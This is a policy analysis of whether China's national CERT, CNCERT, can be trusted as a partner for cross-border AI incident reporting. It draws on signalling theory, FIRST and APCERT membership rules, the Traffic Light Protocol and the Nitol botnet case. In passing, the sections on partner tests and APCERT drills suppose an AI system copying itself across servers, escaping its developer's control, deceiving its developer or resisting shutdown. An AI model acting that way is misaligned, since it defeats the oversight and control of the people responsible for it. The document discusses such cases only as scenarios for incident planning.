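# CNCERT's foreign partnerships and its accusations against the United States: is it a credible partner for sharing AI risk information?

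## What is CNCERT, and what would show that it can be trusted?

CNCERT is China's national computer emergency response team, the body that takes reports of attacks on the country's computer networks and coordinates the response. Its full name is the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC). It belongs to the international associations of such teams and has agreements with dozens of foreign counterparts. CNCERT and other Chinese bodies have also published reports that accuse the United States of cyberattacks. These accusations are *public attributions*, official public statements that a named state or agency carried out a cyberattack.

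Whether an agency with that record is a good partner now matters for artificial intelligence as well. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm, and its effects can cross borders. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the United States and China announced a government dialogue on AI after their summit in mid-May 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel needs an agency at the Chinese end, and foreign governments will have to decide what to tell that agency and how much of its reporting to believe.

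### The work of a national CERT

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Mō mātou About us*, says a CERT receives reports of incidents, tracks them, and advises the people it serves on how to respond and prevent further attacks. Many countries prefer to call the same kind of team a CSIRT (computer security incident response team), because CERT is a registered trademark of Carnegie Mellon University. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a brief for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), found no universal definition of a national CSIRT, but says the state usually designates one team, often a governmental one, as the central coordinator for incidents in the country and the official contact for teams abroad.

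Phishing, the use of fake messages or copies of trusted websites to steal passwords, shows why the foreign contact matters. Suppose that customers of a bank in Chile receive messages leading to a copy of the bank's login page, hosted on a rented server in China. The bank reports it to the Chilean team, which can warn the customers but has no authority over a Chinese hosting company and probably knows nobody there. A request through police and courts would take far longer than the thieves need. So the team writes to its Chinese counterpart, giving the page's address, the times at which it was live, and any *indicators of compromise* (traces of an intrusion, such as file fingerprints and network addresses, that others can search for). The counterpart checks the page and calls the hosting company, which takes the page down. If all goes well, the counterpart also reports back on what the server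 held, perhaps a list of customers who had typed in their passwords.

CNCERT has described a case in which it asked for help. In January 2020, according to its account in China Daily, it found someone sending phishing emails from an address whose domain also carried links to malicious documents. It contacted the company that had registered the domain and the relevant national CERT abroad, and the company suspended the domain the same day.

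Governments have endorsed this kind of cooperation among national teams for years. In 2015 a UN group of experts urged states to support it, according to GPPi's *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (2015). But no one can compel a foreign team to answer. Dominioni and Hinkel consulted staff from twelve national teams, including Russia's and Japan's but not China's or America's, and concluded that lack of trust is the systemic obstacle. They attribute it partly to governments that politicise technical work or treat it too much as a matter of national security, and partly to staff turnover, because personal relationships are lost when an officer leaves. They add that some teams may help with a foreign incident only once it is spreading to their own users.

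### CNCERT in outline

CNCERT was founded in August 2001, according to its English-language profile, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China*. It has a presence in 31 provinces, autonomous regions and municipalities, runs the China National Vulnerability Database, and coordinates network operators, domain registrars, security companies and universities when a serious incident occurs. By late 2022, it had partnerships with 275 organisations in 82 countries and regions, had memoranda with 33 of them, and handled more than 100,000 incidents a year, according to China Daily's *The shining stars of cyberspace forging a digital future* (2022). CNCERT calls itself a "non-governmental non-profit" technical centre, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places it under the Cyberspace Administration of China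 (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of online services, data and AI. In September 2025, CNCERT and a standards body under the CAC also released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding catalogue of nearly thirty risks, including the loss of human control over advanced systems.

### When an act counts as evidence

Any agency will describe itself as a reliable partner, whether or not it is one. Economists and political scientists call the study of this problem signalling theory. A *signal* is an observable act from which others infer a hidden quality, and the theory is about when that inference is sound.

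*Job Market Signaling*, by the economist Michael Spence (1973), uses hiring to show when a signal is informative. An employer can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, because schooling is harder for the less productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain level, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching *y*\* would raise a less productive applicant's wage by 1 at a cost of *y*\*, so these applicants won't do it if *y*\* is above 1. The more productive applicants face half that cost and will do it if *y*\* is below 2. Education therefore sorts the applicants correctly when *y*\* is between 1 and 2, even though in this example it doesn't make them more productive.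 If *y*\* is below 1, everyone reaches it and the employer learns nothing.

The same reasoning applies to agencies, with reliability in place of productivity. An act is informative only if unreliable parties would seldom do it.

Spence used "signals" for observable attributes that people can alter and "indices" for those they cannot, such as age. He borrowed both terms from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) contrasted indices with signals that a state can send "on the cheap". As *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains, Jervis's indices require too great a sacrifice, or are too much a part of the actor, to serve as a disguise. A speech about shared security is a signal that takes little effort to send. CNCERT's position under the CAC and the laws that bind it are closer to indices, because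 CNCERT cannot change them to impress a foreign visitor.

The cost that makes a signal believable can take several forms. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished sinking costs, such as the money a government spends mobilising troops, from tying hands, as when leaders commit themselves before a domestic audience that would punish them for backing out. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs, which fall due in the future whatever the other side does, and reducible costs, which the sender pays now and can offset later by keeping its word. An agency that buys secure equipment for a joint hotline sinks a cost. If it is firmly committed to staffing the line every night for years, it also takes on instalment costs. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made signals more credible even when the costs were low, while the other three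 types did so only when the costs were high. This is discouraging for CERTs, because much of what they do to show goodwill, such as holding a workshop or signing a memorandum, costs little.

Rivals take a risk when they cooperate, and willingness to take that risk can signal trustworthiness. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used a formal model to show that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Laboratory tests in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects in Kydd's model. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, is less hopeful. He argues that a credible signal has to hurt a dishonest sender, though in principle it need not hurt an honest one. In practice, the most prominent reassuring gestures put the honest sender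 at risk too. For example, a CERT that reports a flaw in its own country's systems gives a rival something to exploit. An honest CERT may keep quiet for that reason alone, and outsiders can't distinguish its silence from a dishonest agency's.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a government thinks a foreign agency is 50% likely to be reliable. It then learns that the agency has joined an international association, which 95% of reliable agencies and 80% of unreliable ones do. Among 100 reliable and 100 unreliable agencies, 95 reliable and 80 unreliable ones would have joined. The chance that a member is reliable is therefore 95 in 175, or about 54%, only slightly higher than the original 50%.

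Now suppose the agency instead discloses an incident that embarrasses its own government, and that 40% of reliable agencies would do so but only 5% of unreliable ones. Of every 45 agencies that disclose, 40 are reliable, so the chance that this agency is reliable rises to about 89%. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two rates, which is about 1.2 for joining and 8 for disclosing.

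| Invented signal | Rate among reliable agencies | Rate among unreliable agencies | Chance of reliability after seeing it | Chance after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining an association | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Disclosing an embarrassing incident | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

The last column shows the estimate when an agency does not take each step. Joining proves very little, but staying out would count heavily against an agency, because nearly every reliable agency joins. A disclosure that embarrasses the agency's own government is much stronger evidence of reliability, but most reliable agencies in the example never make one, so its absence lowers the estimate only to 39%. An observer who has never seen CNCERT embarrass Beijing therefore has some reason to doubt its reliability, but nothing close to proof that it is unreliable.

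About twelve acts like joining an association would be as strong evidence as a single embarrassing disclosure, if each were independent of the rest. They rarely are, since an agency that joins one association for the sake of appearances will join the next for the same reason. The effect also depends on the reader's starting point. A sceptic who begins with a 20% belief that CNCERT can be trusted would move to 23% on learning of the membership, or to 67% on learning of the disclosure.

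By the same reasoning, a public accusation against the United States should lower trust in the agency that makes it only to the extent that unreliable agencies make such accusations more often than reliable ones do. If any Chinese agency would publish one when told to, doing so is poor evidence about whether the agency is honest, though it is better evidence about whether it is free to refuse.

Research on states suggests two further cautions. Yoder points out that the receiver of a cooperative signal often cannot tell which issue motivated it. CNCERT's quick work against phishing may mean only that it too wants the phishing stopped. Evidence also goes out of date. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) note that the standard models assume the sender's character stays fixed, whereas real governments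 change their personnel and aims. A new director or reporting law could make a CERT's ten years of good conduct a poor guide to its future behavior.

### Five tests for a partner

Trusting an agency can mean trusting its skill, its honesty or its freedom to act, and an agency may have one of these without the others. For example, a very able team can mislead its partners, and an honest team can be under orders to say nothing. Skill is nearly enough for dealing with a phishing server, because both governments normally want it gone and anyone can check whether the page is still up. An AI incident may require much more than skill. If thieves copy the files of an advanced AI model and the developer's government sends out a warning, that government cannot see what the recipients do with the details, and some of them might want the model themselves.

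The question of whether CNCERT can be trusted breaks down into five tests: competence, candour, discretion, independence and reachability. Competence requires skill. Candour and discretion require honesty, although an agency also needs some freedom to act if it is to keep a secret from its own superiors. Independence is that freedom, and reachability requires both skill and freedom.

Competence means that the agency can recognise an incident, analyse it correctly and get it contained. Foreign teams that have worked with CNCERT can judge this best, and the best measures are its response times and the quality of the technical data it sends. CNCERT's own totals are weaker evidence, because it decides for itself what counts as a handled incident. Spence observed that a signal can be informative for some kinds of job and not for others. Likewise, CNCERT's long record with malicious servers may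 be little guide to how well it would handle failures in AI models. The AI framework of 2025 shows that CNCERT is involved in the subject, but a competent analysis of a real AI failure would be much better evidence of its ability.

An agency is candid if its reports are true and don't omit damaging facts, including those that embarrass its own government. CNCERT's China Daily account of its successes contains no facts of that kind. It describes seven cases between 2019 and 2021, and in each one CNCERT was giving a warning or asking others for help. The culprits were either the hacker group Anonymous or people CNCERT did not name. None of the cases describes CNCERT taking down a server in China at a foreign team's request, although CNCERT/CC lists incidents reported by other national CERTs among its priorities. Such requests may be too routine to include in a selection of successes. Better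 evidence of candour would be corrections of its own mistakes, prompt warnings about flaws in Chinese products, and technical claims that outsiders have been able to check.

Discretion means that the agency passes information only to recipients the sender has agreed to, and that nobody uses it to mount an attack or make a political point in public. This is probably the hardest of the five to test, because the sender may see no trace of successful misuse. The rules that determine which other agencies can demand CNCERT's information, and whether it may refuse, are therefore a better guide than its visible conduct. A sender can also start with low-value information and watch whether it turns up elsewhere. Patell and Guest describe the weakness of this method in the case of states, where an aggressive actor can feign restraint while the stakes are small and break its word once they are large.

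Independence means that the agency can act on technical grounds without asking for political permission, even when relations between countries are bad. A team can be independent in this sense while being part of government. Dominioni and Hinkel say that most national teams work under some government department. Citing a 2021 UN expert report, they say governments should avoid politicising the teams and should respect the independent character of their functions. So neither CNCERT's description of itself as non-governmental nor its place under the CAC shows whether it is independent. Better evidence would be whether CNCERT kept answering another country's team during a diplomatic quarrel, and whether it has ever contradicted another Chinese agency or declined to put its name to an accusation.

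To be reachable, CNCERT needs someone who understands the message to answer at any hour, and it needs to get the message to people with the power to act on it, which is harder. CNCERT/CC advertises round-the-clock reporting and a hotline number for English speakers. It also promises to tell anyone who files a report whether it has accepted the case, the reason if it has not, and the outcome. Test calls and joint drills would show whether it does this. Getting the message to the right people is harder because, according to Sheehan, the people in China's AI bureaucracy who are best placed to engage with Americans often hold little real power, and those who hold it often lack the experience or inclination to deal with foreigners. A phishing report rarely has to go further than a hosting company, but a warning that an AI system has escaped its developer's control might have to reach national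 leaders within hours. A past case in which a foreign warning to CNCERT led to a decision above CNCERT's own level would be evidence that it can pass such warnings up.

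## What does membership of FIRST and APCERT require, and what does it prove?

CNCERT belongs to two associations of incident response teams, the worldwide Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) and the regional Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT). A foreign official can look up both memberships in minutes. Their value depends on what a team must do to join and what would make it lose its membership.

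FIRST is much larger than APCERT. By January 2026 it had more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). It had 540 in November 2020, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *First things first* (2020), in which a team at the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that it had just joined. Members include national CERTs, corporate teams at firms such as Google and Airbus, and CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency. CNCERT is also a member, so it already shares a mailing list and a directory of contacts with CISA, one of its most important American counterparts.

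### Getting into FIRST

Admission to FIRST takes fifteen steps and about seven months (FIRST, 2023). A candidate team fills in a form and finds two existing members to sponsor it. The main sponsor must come from outside the candidate's parent organisation, and FIRST advises candidates to approach teams they have already worked with. The candidate then assesses itself with the Security Incident Management Maturity Model (SIM3), a checklist covering a team's organisation, staff, tools and procedures. The main sponsor reviews the answers and spends about a day inspecting the candidate's premises and systems, in person or by video call. Both sponsors write letters of support. The secretariat checks the file, a committee reviews it, and every member team can object before the board votes.

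The sponsors must also discuss trust with the candidate and judge whether it has the right values for the community. FIRST offers no measure for this and leaves it to their professional judgement. In its template for the letters, each sponsor attests that it has worked with the candidate and trusts it to be a good contributor.

FIRST announced in April 2026 that its annual team fee, now $2,800, will rise to $3,000 in 2027. Either amount is small for a national agency, so paying it reveals little about a member. The sponsors' letters are more informative, because a team that vouches for a bad candidate presumably loses some standing.

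SIM3 gives each item a score from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means that the team has written the item down, 3 that the head of the team has formally approved it, and 4 that someone above the team regularly checks it. FIRST sets a minimum score for only eleven of the 44 items on its list. Seven require a 3 and four require a 2. None requires a 4, so a team can join without anyone above it regularly checking these items. The table sorts some of the items by the five tests of a partner.

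| Test | FIRST sets a minimum score for | FIRST sets no minimum score for |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A mandate and a description of services; at least three staff, who may be part-time | Training, tools, and procedures for detecting and resolving incidents |
| Candour | A code of conduct | Reviews of the team's own performance; policy on releasing incident statistics |
| Discretion | A procedure for handling confidential reports | A wider security policy |
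| Independence | A statement of the team's authority over those it serves | Freedom from political direction, which is not a SIM3 item |
| Reachability | Contact details and service hours; a procedure for taking a problem to senior management | An emergency contact procedure; speed of response |

The right-hand column contains much of what a foreign government would want to know. For example, under SIM3 a person should react to another team's report within two working days, which is a long time if the report concerns an AI system that is copying itself from server to server. FIRST does not require even that, though applicants must supply an emergency telephone number. Teams must also have a procedure for reaching senior management, but for a team that serves outside organisations, as a national CERT does, this means the management of those organisations, such as a telecoms operator's executives,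 and not national leaders.

In practice, sponsors look at more than the minimum. FIRST strongly encourages them to review the remaining items and examine the candidate's physical and network security. A team that could not handle an incident would also struggle to find two others to sponsor it. Admission is therefore some evidence of competence, and it shows that at least two outside teams have dealt with the candidate and been satisfied.

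For CNCERT, however, the evidence is old, because any assessment by its sponsors took place nearly eighteen years ago or earlier. FIRST's list of members archived in January 2009 already includes CNCERT, and FIRST began to use SIM3 for admissions only in November 2021. The FIRST Operational Framework archived in 2009 required nominations from two members, a visit by at least one of them, and a two-thirds vote of the steering committee, which could agree to waive the visit. Membership then lasted as long as the team paid its fee, unless it resigned or the committee removed it.

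### The Traffic Light Protocol

FIRST members and many other security teams label the information they send each other using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which specifies how widely the recipient may share it. FIRST maintains the standard and published the current version, TLP 2.0, in 2022.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
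| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Most of the important information is shared under the levels in the middle of the table. APCERT (2024) marked its annual report for 2023 TLP:CLEAR, the least restrictive level.

The labels work well between companies but less neatly with a national CERT. Suppose that thieves have copied the files of an advanced AI model, and a foreign government sends CNCERT the network addresses they used. Under TLP:RED, the officers who read the message could not pass the addresses to the Chinese network operators able to block them. Under TLP:AMBER, CNCERT could pass them to its clients, which the standard defines as those who receive cybersecurity services from it. For a national team, that might include telecoms operators,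 state companies and ministries. TLP:AMBER+STRICT rules out the clients and limits sharing to CNCERT's own organisation, but leaves open whether that includes the CAC, the regulator above it. A sender who cares about this should name the permitted recipients in the message, which the standard allows.

A TLP label is a request to limit sharing. It does not encrypt a file or prevent anyone from forwarding it, and it cannot release a recipient from a legal duty to hand information over. FIRST acknowledges in its checklist that local law affects how a team handles confidential reports, but the question about legal constraints on information handling is optional on its application form, so a team could join without telling other members that its government has a right to read their messages.

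The rules on respecting the labels are looser than an outsider might expect. The 2009 framework required all participants to keep to the limits set by the source of the information, which only the source could relax, and barred them from passing on anything that came without instructions. The 2023 procedure, by contrast, has applicants describe their use of TLP but makes neither TLP nor FIRST's code of ethics mandatory, though FIRST strongly recommends both. Applicants must have a code of conduct, but it need not be FIRST's. FIRST's code includes duties of confidentiality and reasoning from evidence, which would be relevant to CNCERT if the code were binding.

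Under the 2009 framework, the steering committee could suspend or expel a member by a two-thirds vote for breaking the rules or failing to cooperate, but had to let it put its case before expulsion. A team whose label is ignored can act faster by no longer sending the member anything useful and by warning friendly teams. Both penalties depend on someone noticing the breach. To use invented numbers, if a member leaks five confidential messages and the senders have a one-in-ten chance of tracing each leak, there is a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that they trace none. Someone who began 50% sure of the member's discretion should then be only 63% sure after learning that its record is clean. If the member quietly uses the information for espionage, the chance of tracing it is probably well below one in ten, which makes a clean record even weaker evidence of discretion.

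### APCERT and its drills

CNCERT has been much more prominent in APCERT than in FIRST. It helped found APCERT and has sat on its steering committee, served as deputy chair and led the working group on information sharing. The ten-member FIRST board elected for 2026–27 includes nobody from a Chinese team.

APCERT, founded in 2003, has more than thirty operational members, all of them response teams in the Asia-Pacific region. They elect the steering committee and can stand for it. Several classes of partner, including companies and organisations from outside the region, take part without a vote. Each operational member names a point of contact for urgent incidents, and working groups cover subjects such as malware, training and information sharing.

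APCERT's admission process is similar to FIRST's. According to Loop Tonga, Australia's cyber security centre sponsored the application from Tonga's national team and visited in October 2019 to assess the team's mandate, operations and processes, leaving the decision to APCERT's steering committee. ProPakistani's *Pakistan Joins Asia Pacific Cyber Response Network* (2026) reported that the committee approved Pakistan's national team in February 2026.

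CNCERT's elected offices are better evidence than its membership. The voters were neighbouring teams, many of which had exchanged reports with CNCERT for years, and they would have had little reason to put an incompetent or unresponsive team in charge of information sharing. Still, a vote for China's national team may also reflect the country's size or a wish to keep China engaged. Other teams can judge CNCERT's answers to their requests more easily than they can tell where their information went afterwards.

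APCERT also tests its members in a drill every year. Organisers send the teams a series of messages about a fictional attack, and the teams have a few hours to analyse the attached files and logs, contact each other and draft warnings. About two dozen teams from around twenty economies usually take part. The theme of the 29 July 2025 drill was "When Ransomware Meets Generative AI", according to TWCERT/CC (2025), one of Taiwan's response teams. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. TWCERT/CC described the exercise as a check on its ability to handle threats from the misuse of generative AI.

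A drill like this is useful evidence that a team can be reached, because a team that does not answer fails in front of its peers. It also shows some skill in analysis. But the participants know the date in advance, the attacker is imaginary, and nothing they find can embarrass a government. The 2025 theme was criminals using AI to carry out a familiar kind of attack, so a team could do very well without knowing what to do about a model that deceives its developer or resists shutdown.

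Chinese and Taiwanese teams both belong to APCERT, which calls its members "economies" instead of countries. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and objects to its taking part in most international bodies as a state. The teams' shared membership shows that technical contact can continue despite one of the region's worst political disputes. It is weaker evidence that CNCERT can choose its contacts independently, since Beijing has also accepted Taiwan as a member economy in the trade body APEC and presumably approves of the same arrangement here.

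### The suspensions of Huawei and the Russian teams

FIRST has suspended members, but the best-known cases had little to do with the members' conduct. In September 2019 it suspended Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, saying it did so to comply with changing US export regulations (TechNode, 2019). FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that FIRST acted on legal advice after the rules changed the month before. FIRST is an American corporation, and US law can treat the technical information its members exchange as an export.

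FIRST did not present Huawei's suspension as a punishment, and its executive director, Chris Gibson, said everyone should work to limit the effect of sanctions and export rules on incident responders. TechNode pointed out that the suspension could put Huawei's many users at risk, because members share threat intelligence. FierceTelecom described the suspension as temporary. A directory on Ransomware.live, updated in June 2026, lists Huawei's product security team among China's response teams but does not record whether the team is back in FIRST.

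FIRST suspended Russian members in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2022) announced that FIRST had temporarily suspended its membership. FIRST had admitted the team only sixteen months earlier, after what Kaspersky called a rigorous assessment. The company objected that the decision called into question "the fundamental principle of trust". CovertAction Magazine, which is hostile to both FIRST and Washington, says FIRST also suspended other Russian members, including the central bank's team, the response centre RU-CERT, a subsidiary of the state-controlled Sberbank and the security arm of the telecoms company Rostelecom. It says FIRST excluded Belarusian teams too.

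If that list is right, misconduct is a very unlikely explanation, because a central bank, a telecoms company and several competing security firms would all have had to break FIRST's rules at about the same time. They had their country in common. It is less clear than in Huawei's case whether sanctions law left FIRST's board any choice, since the board may also have thought that members would stop sharing information if Russian teams were present. Some contact with Russia has continued elsewhere, for example in Dominioni and Hinkel's consultations.

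Good standing in FIRST means only that a member has paid its fee, that two-thirds of the leadership have not voted against it, and that its country or company is not excluded because of American law or a war. The 2009 grounds for removal do not include spying, misleading the public or accusing another member's government of an attack. FIRST acknowledges that it "exercises no authority over the organization and operation of individual member teams". CNCERT's membership is therefore not evidence that anyone has examined its public accusations against the United States. A suspension from FIRST would also not be enough to show that CNCERT had done anything wrong.

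The suspensions also show a practical weakness in relying on FIRST. Governments tend to impose sanctions when relations are at their worst, which is also when it might be hardest to deliver a warning about a dangerous AI incident by other means. If the United States put CNCERT or its parent body under restrictions like Huawei's, FIRST's lawyers might advise suspending CNCERT within weeks. A government channel for AI incidents would therefore need a contact list and legal permission to operate that don't depend on FIRST.

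### Trust between people

Many people who work in CERTs would object that the associations' rules matter much less than the relationships between people who meet every year and fix problems together in between. *CSIRTs and Global Cybersecurity* (Tanczer, Brass and Carr, 2018) makes an academic version of this argument. It draws on interviews with staff of such teams and describes them as an *epistemic community*, a group of experts across many countries who share a body of knowledge and standards of good practice. It argues that these experts practise a kind of science diplomacy and can sometimes work around geopolitical tensions that stop politicians from cooperating.

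Members of FIRST and APCERT have plenty of occasions to meet in person. According to FIRST, about 700 people attended its annual conference in Denver in June 2026, where CISA was the local host. In November, South Korea's national team hosted a joint meeting in Busan for FIRST's Asia-Pacific members and APCERT. FIRST's chair, Olivier Caleff, defended the cost of travelling to such events in his autumn message, even though video calls are now common.

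The argument is quite strong. Someone who has dealt with the same CNCERT officer for ten years knows things that no checklist covers, such as whether the officer answers the phone at night or admits mistakes. If the officer has repeatedly volunteered bad news about Chinese networks, that is evidence of candour, and probably better than anything in FIRST's files. The officer may also be able to change the subject to hint that a question has become too sensitive to answer.

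But the people Tanczer, Brass and Carr interviewed were describing their own profession, and had reason to think well of it. In 2022, the Russian teams lost their place in FIRST, however well their colleagues there knew them. Dominioni and Hinkel also found that this kind of trust is lost when the officer leaves.

The more serious difficulty for CNCERT is that even an honest officer may not be free to keep a message confidential. FIRST's 2009 framework noted that participants act as employees of their parent organisations, and it made each team responsible first to those it serves at home. *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026 White Paper* (2026), by the Australian response team AUSCERT, finds that CERTs have moved beyond technical work into policy influence and cross-border risk management, while their governance still varies widely. An officer at a university and one at an internet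 regulator can trust each other completely, but the regulator's officer may still have to forward a confidential message, however unwillingly, to a superior the sender has never met.

Most of these friendships grew out of work on malware, phishing and software flaws, and the officers in them may not know anyone at the Chinese companies that train advanced AI models. The associations have begun to address AI, and FIRST's meeting in Amsterdam in March 2027 will be about its use in attack and defence. The programme covers malware written with the help of language models, model poisoning, and forensics in AI systems, all of which are close to what CERTs already do.

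## What do CNCERT's agreements with individual countries do?

CNCERT also deals with foreign teams directly, under arrangements that don't depend on FIRST. That independence matters to Japan's national team, JPCERT/CC. In *Introduction to International Cybersecurity Cooperation*, JPCERT/CC's head of international affairs, Komiyama (2024), listed American sanctions among the things that make cooperation harder. He noted that the 2019 suspensions also covered the Chinese camera makers Dahua and Hikvision, and the 2022 ones all ten Russian and Belarusian teams.

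CNCERT counts its direct ties in two ways, as "international cooperation partnerships" and as signed memoranda. Its 33 memoranda in 2022 covered about one in eight of its partners. CNCERT's own account in China Daily gives 274 partners in 81 countries and regions, while the World Internet Conference's *CNCERT network security incident disposal cooperation* gives 275 in 82. CNCERT helped found the World Internet Conference, so the second count is not independent. By 2023 CNCERT had 289 partners in 83 countries and regions, according to its chapter in APCERT's annual report, which gives no new figure for memoranda.

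Well over a hundred of the partners in these totals must be organisations other than national CERTs, such as companies or university teams, because there are on average more than three partners per country or region and few countries have more than two national teams.

### What the partners promise

Xu Yuan, a senior engineer at CNCERT, designed the partnership programme. According to her profile on the World Internet Conference website, its purpose is to handle cross-border incidents and share information. The profile mentions no specific duties, such as a deadline for answering a request, and a partner may have agreed to little more than exchanging contact details.

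CNCERT does not seem to publish its memorandums of understanding, but one between other organisations in the region gives an idea of what such documents contain. JPNIC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is between Japan's registry of internet addresses and KISA, the agency that runs South Korea's national incident response team for the private sector. The two sides agree to meet once a year, taking turns as host, to share recent developments and look for further ways to cooperate.

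CNCERT led a delegation to Hungary for two days and held similar talks with the country's national team. According to CERT-Hungary, the hosts wanted closer relations. The two sides discussed sharing information, protecting critical infrastructure and representing their common interests in the international CERT community. Hungarian police and telecoms officials attended, and three Hungarian IT companies gave presentations.

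Commitments this general don't oblige anyone to answer a message overnight, but they can help an officer who wants to assist a foreign team. If a superior asks why technical data is going abroad, the officer can point to the memorandum.

Kazakhstan has confirmed its agreement with CNCERT. STS JSC's *International cooperation in the field of information security*, a web page of the state company behind Kazakhstan's national team, lists 22 active memoranda, including one with CNCERT. The other signatories include the national teams of Japan and Ukraine, Israel's cyber directorate, and the Russian security companies Kaspersky and Positive Technologies. The signatories are so varied that the memorandum with CNCERT is poor evidence that Kazakhstan trusts China more than it trusts anyone else.

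### Ties with China's neighbours

JPCERT/CC and South Korea's KrCERT/CC both told APCERT that they exchange memoranda with other teams, but neither named CNCERT. The data they receive is better evidence of contact. CNCERT maintains the APCERT Data Exchanger, a platform on which teams share lists of infected computers and malicious web addresses. CNCERT's Zhao (2018) reports in *Cyber Attacks and Countermeasures* that JPCERT/CC received 419 items through it from January to September 2016 and KrCERT/CC received 414, the highest and third-highest totals among the sixteen teams he listed.

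The three countries have also held talks about policy. Korea University, Japan's Keio University and the China Institute of International Studies set up an annual unofficial dialogue on cybersecurity in 2016, and JPCERT/CC presented at the 2018 round, according to KGRI (2018), Keio's research institute. KGRI also recorded that CNCERT staff took part in another round, alongside officials from the CAC and China's foreign ministry. Diplomats met separately and compared national strategies, according to TCS's *3rd Trilateral Cyber Policy Consultation held in Tokyo, Japan* (2017). Such talks help officials get to know each other, but they do not replace handling incidents together.

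Some contact between the technical teams has continued. The programme for the November 2025 conference in Australia, published by APCERT (2025), lists a talk by a CNCERT engineer, Ming Liu, on using large language models in code security. The two slots before his went to researchers from South Korea's and Taiwan's teams, with the South Korean researcher's talk covering how to run AI services securely.

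CNCERT has a more formal arrangement with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). According to the World Internet Conference, Xu Yuan drafted a cooperation mechanism for the national teams of China and the ASEAN states, and their telecommunications ministers endorsed it at a meeting. CNCERT also joins ASEAN's annual drill. The October 2023 drill simulated a series of attacks by politically motivated hackers and involved eighteen teams from the ten ASEAN members and five partner countries.

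ASEAN members don't treat this relationship as exclusive. Laos's small national team told APCERT that in 2023 its staff attended a two-week seminar in China on "Network Security and Information confrontation for Developing Countries". That same year they also went to courses in Japan, a workshop in the United States and several sessions at a training centre in Bangkok that ASEAN runs with Japan.

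CNCERT also lists activity in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping that includes Russia and several Central Asian states, and in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Its chapter for 2023 describes no incidents handled through either. Even a much stronger political promise can be a poor guide to how states behave. China and Russia publicly pledged in 2015 not to attack each other in cyberspace, but Song and Pehamberger (2026) find that the two countries' cyber cooperation is more complicated than their talk of a "no limits" partnership suggests.

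### Contact with the American team

CNCERT's documented contact with the US national team, then called US-CERT, went mainly through APCERT. According to Zhao, US-CERT was a liaison partner of the association and sent more than a hundred emails about malware, botnets, phishing and software flaws to the association's mailing list. CNCERT received these emails as a member of APCERT, so they are not evidence that the two teams worked on cases together.

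*Frank Communication and Sensible Cooperation to Stem Harmful Hacking*, a report from the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, proposed closer cooperation. It recommended that Chinese and American technical experts meet regularly under a neutral facilitator. They would start by discussing how each side prepares for and responds to international incidents, brief their governments, and move on to practical cooperation between internet companies. The plan also included a step for CNCERT and US-CERT.

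It is unclear how much of this contact survives. CISA, which absorbed US-CERT, is at least a member of FIRST, as is CNCERT. CISA was not among the five partners that contributed chapters to APCERT's report for 2023, but most partners did not contribute. By contrast, South Korea's other national team, which belongs to its intelligence service, signed a memorandum with CISA that year. An American officer with an urgent warning for CNCERT could probably find the right address within minutes, but might well not know the person receiving it.

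### The Nitol case

The best-documented case of CNCERT helping to shut down a malicious service in China began in an American court. In 2012 Microsoft was investigating how malware got onto new computers when it found Nitol, a *botnet* (a network of infected machines that criminals control remotely). Disreputable dealers had installed counterfeit copies of Windows containing hidden malware on computers after they left the factory. The infected machines received commands through subdomains of 3322.org, a domain owned by a Chinese businessman, Peng Yong. Dark Reading's *Court-ordered sinkhole operation disrupts Chinese DDoS botnet, other malware enterprises* (2012) reported that the domain hosted 70,000 malicious subdomains and 500 strains of malware.

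In September a federal court in Virginia allowed Microsoft to take over the domain without first hearing Peng's side. An infected computer has to look up a subdomain to find the criminals' server, so whoever answers the lookups can cut the connection. Over 16 days Microsoft blocked more than 609 million connections from over 7.6 million internet addresses, while letting through traffic to subdomains not on its block list. It also began sending data on infected machines to national CERTs in more than forty countries.

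Peng then settled. He regained control of 3322.org and agreed to redirect the malicious subdomains to a *sinkhole*, a harmless server that infected machines reach instead of the criminals' server. CNCERT would manage the sinkhole, help find new malicious subdomains, and work with Peng to warn the owners of infected computers in China. Microsoft dropped the lawsuit and promised CNCERT all its evidence, so that CNCERT could look, under Chinese law, for the people behind the subdomains.

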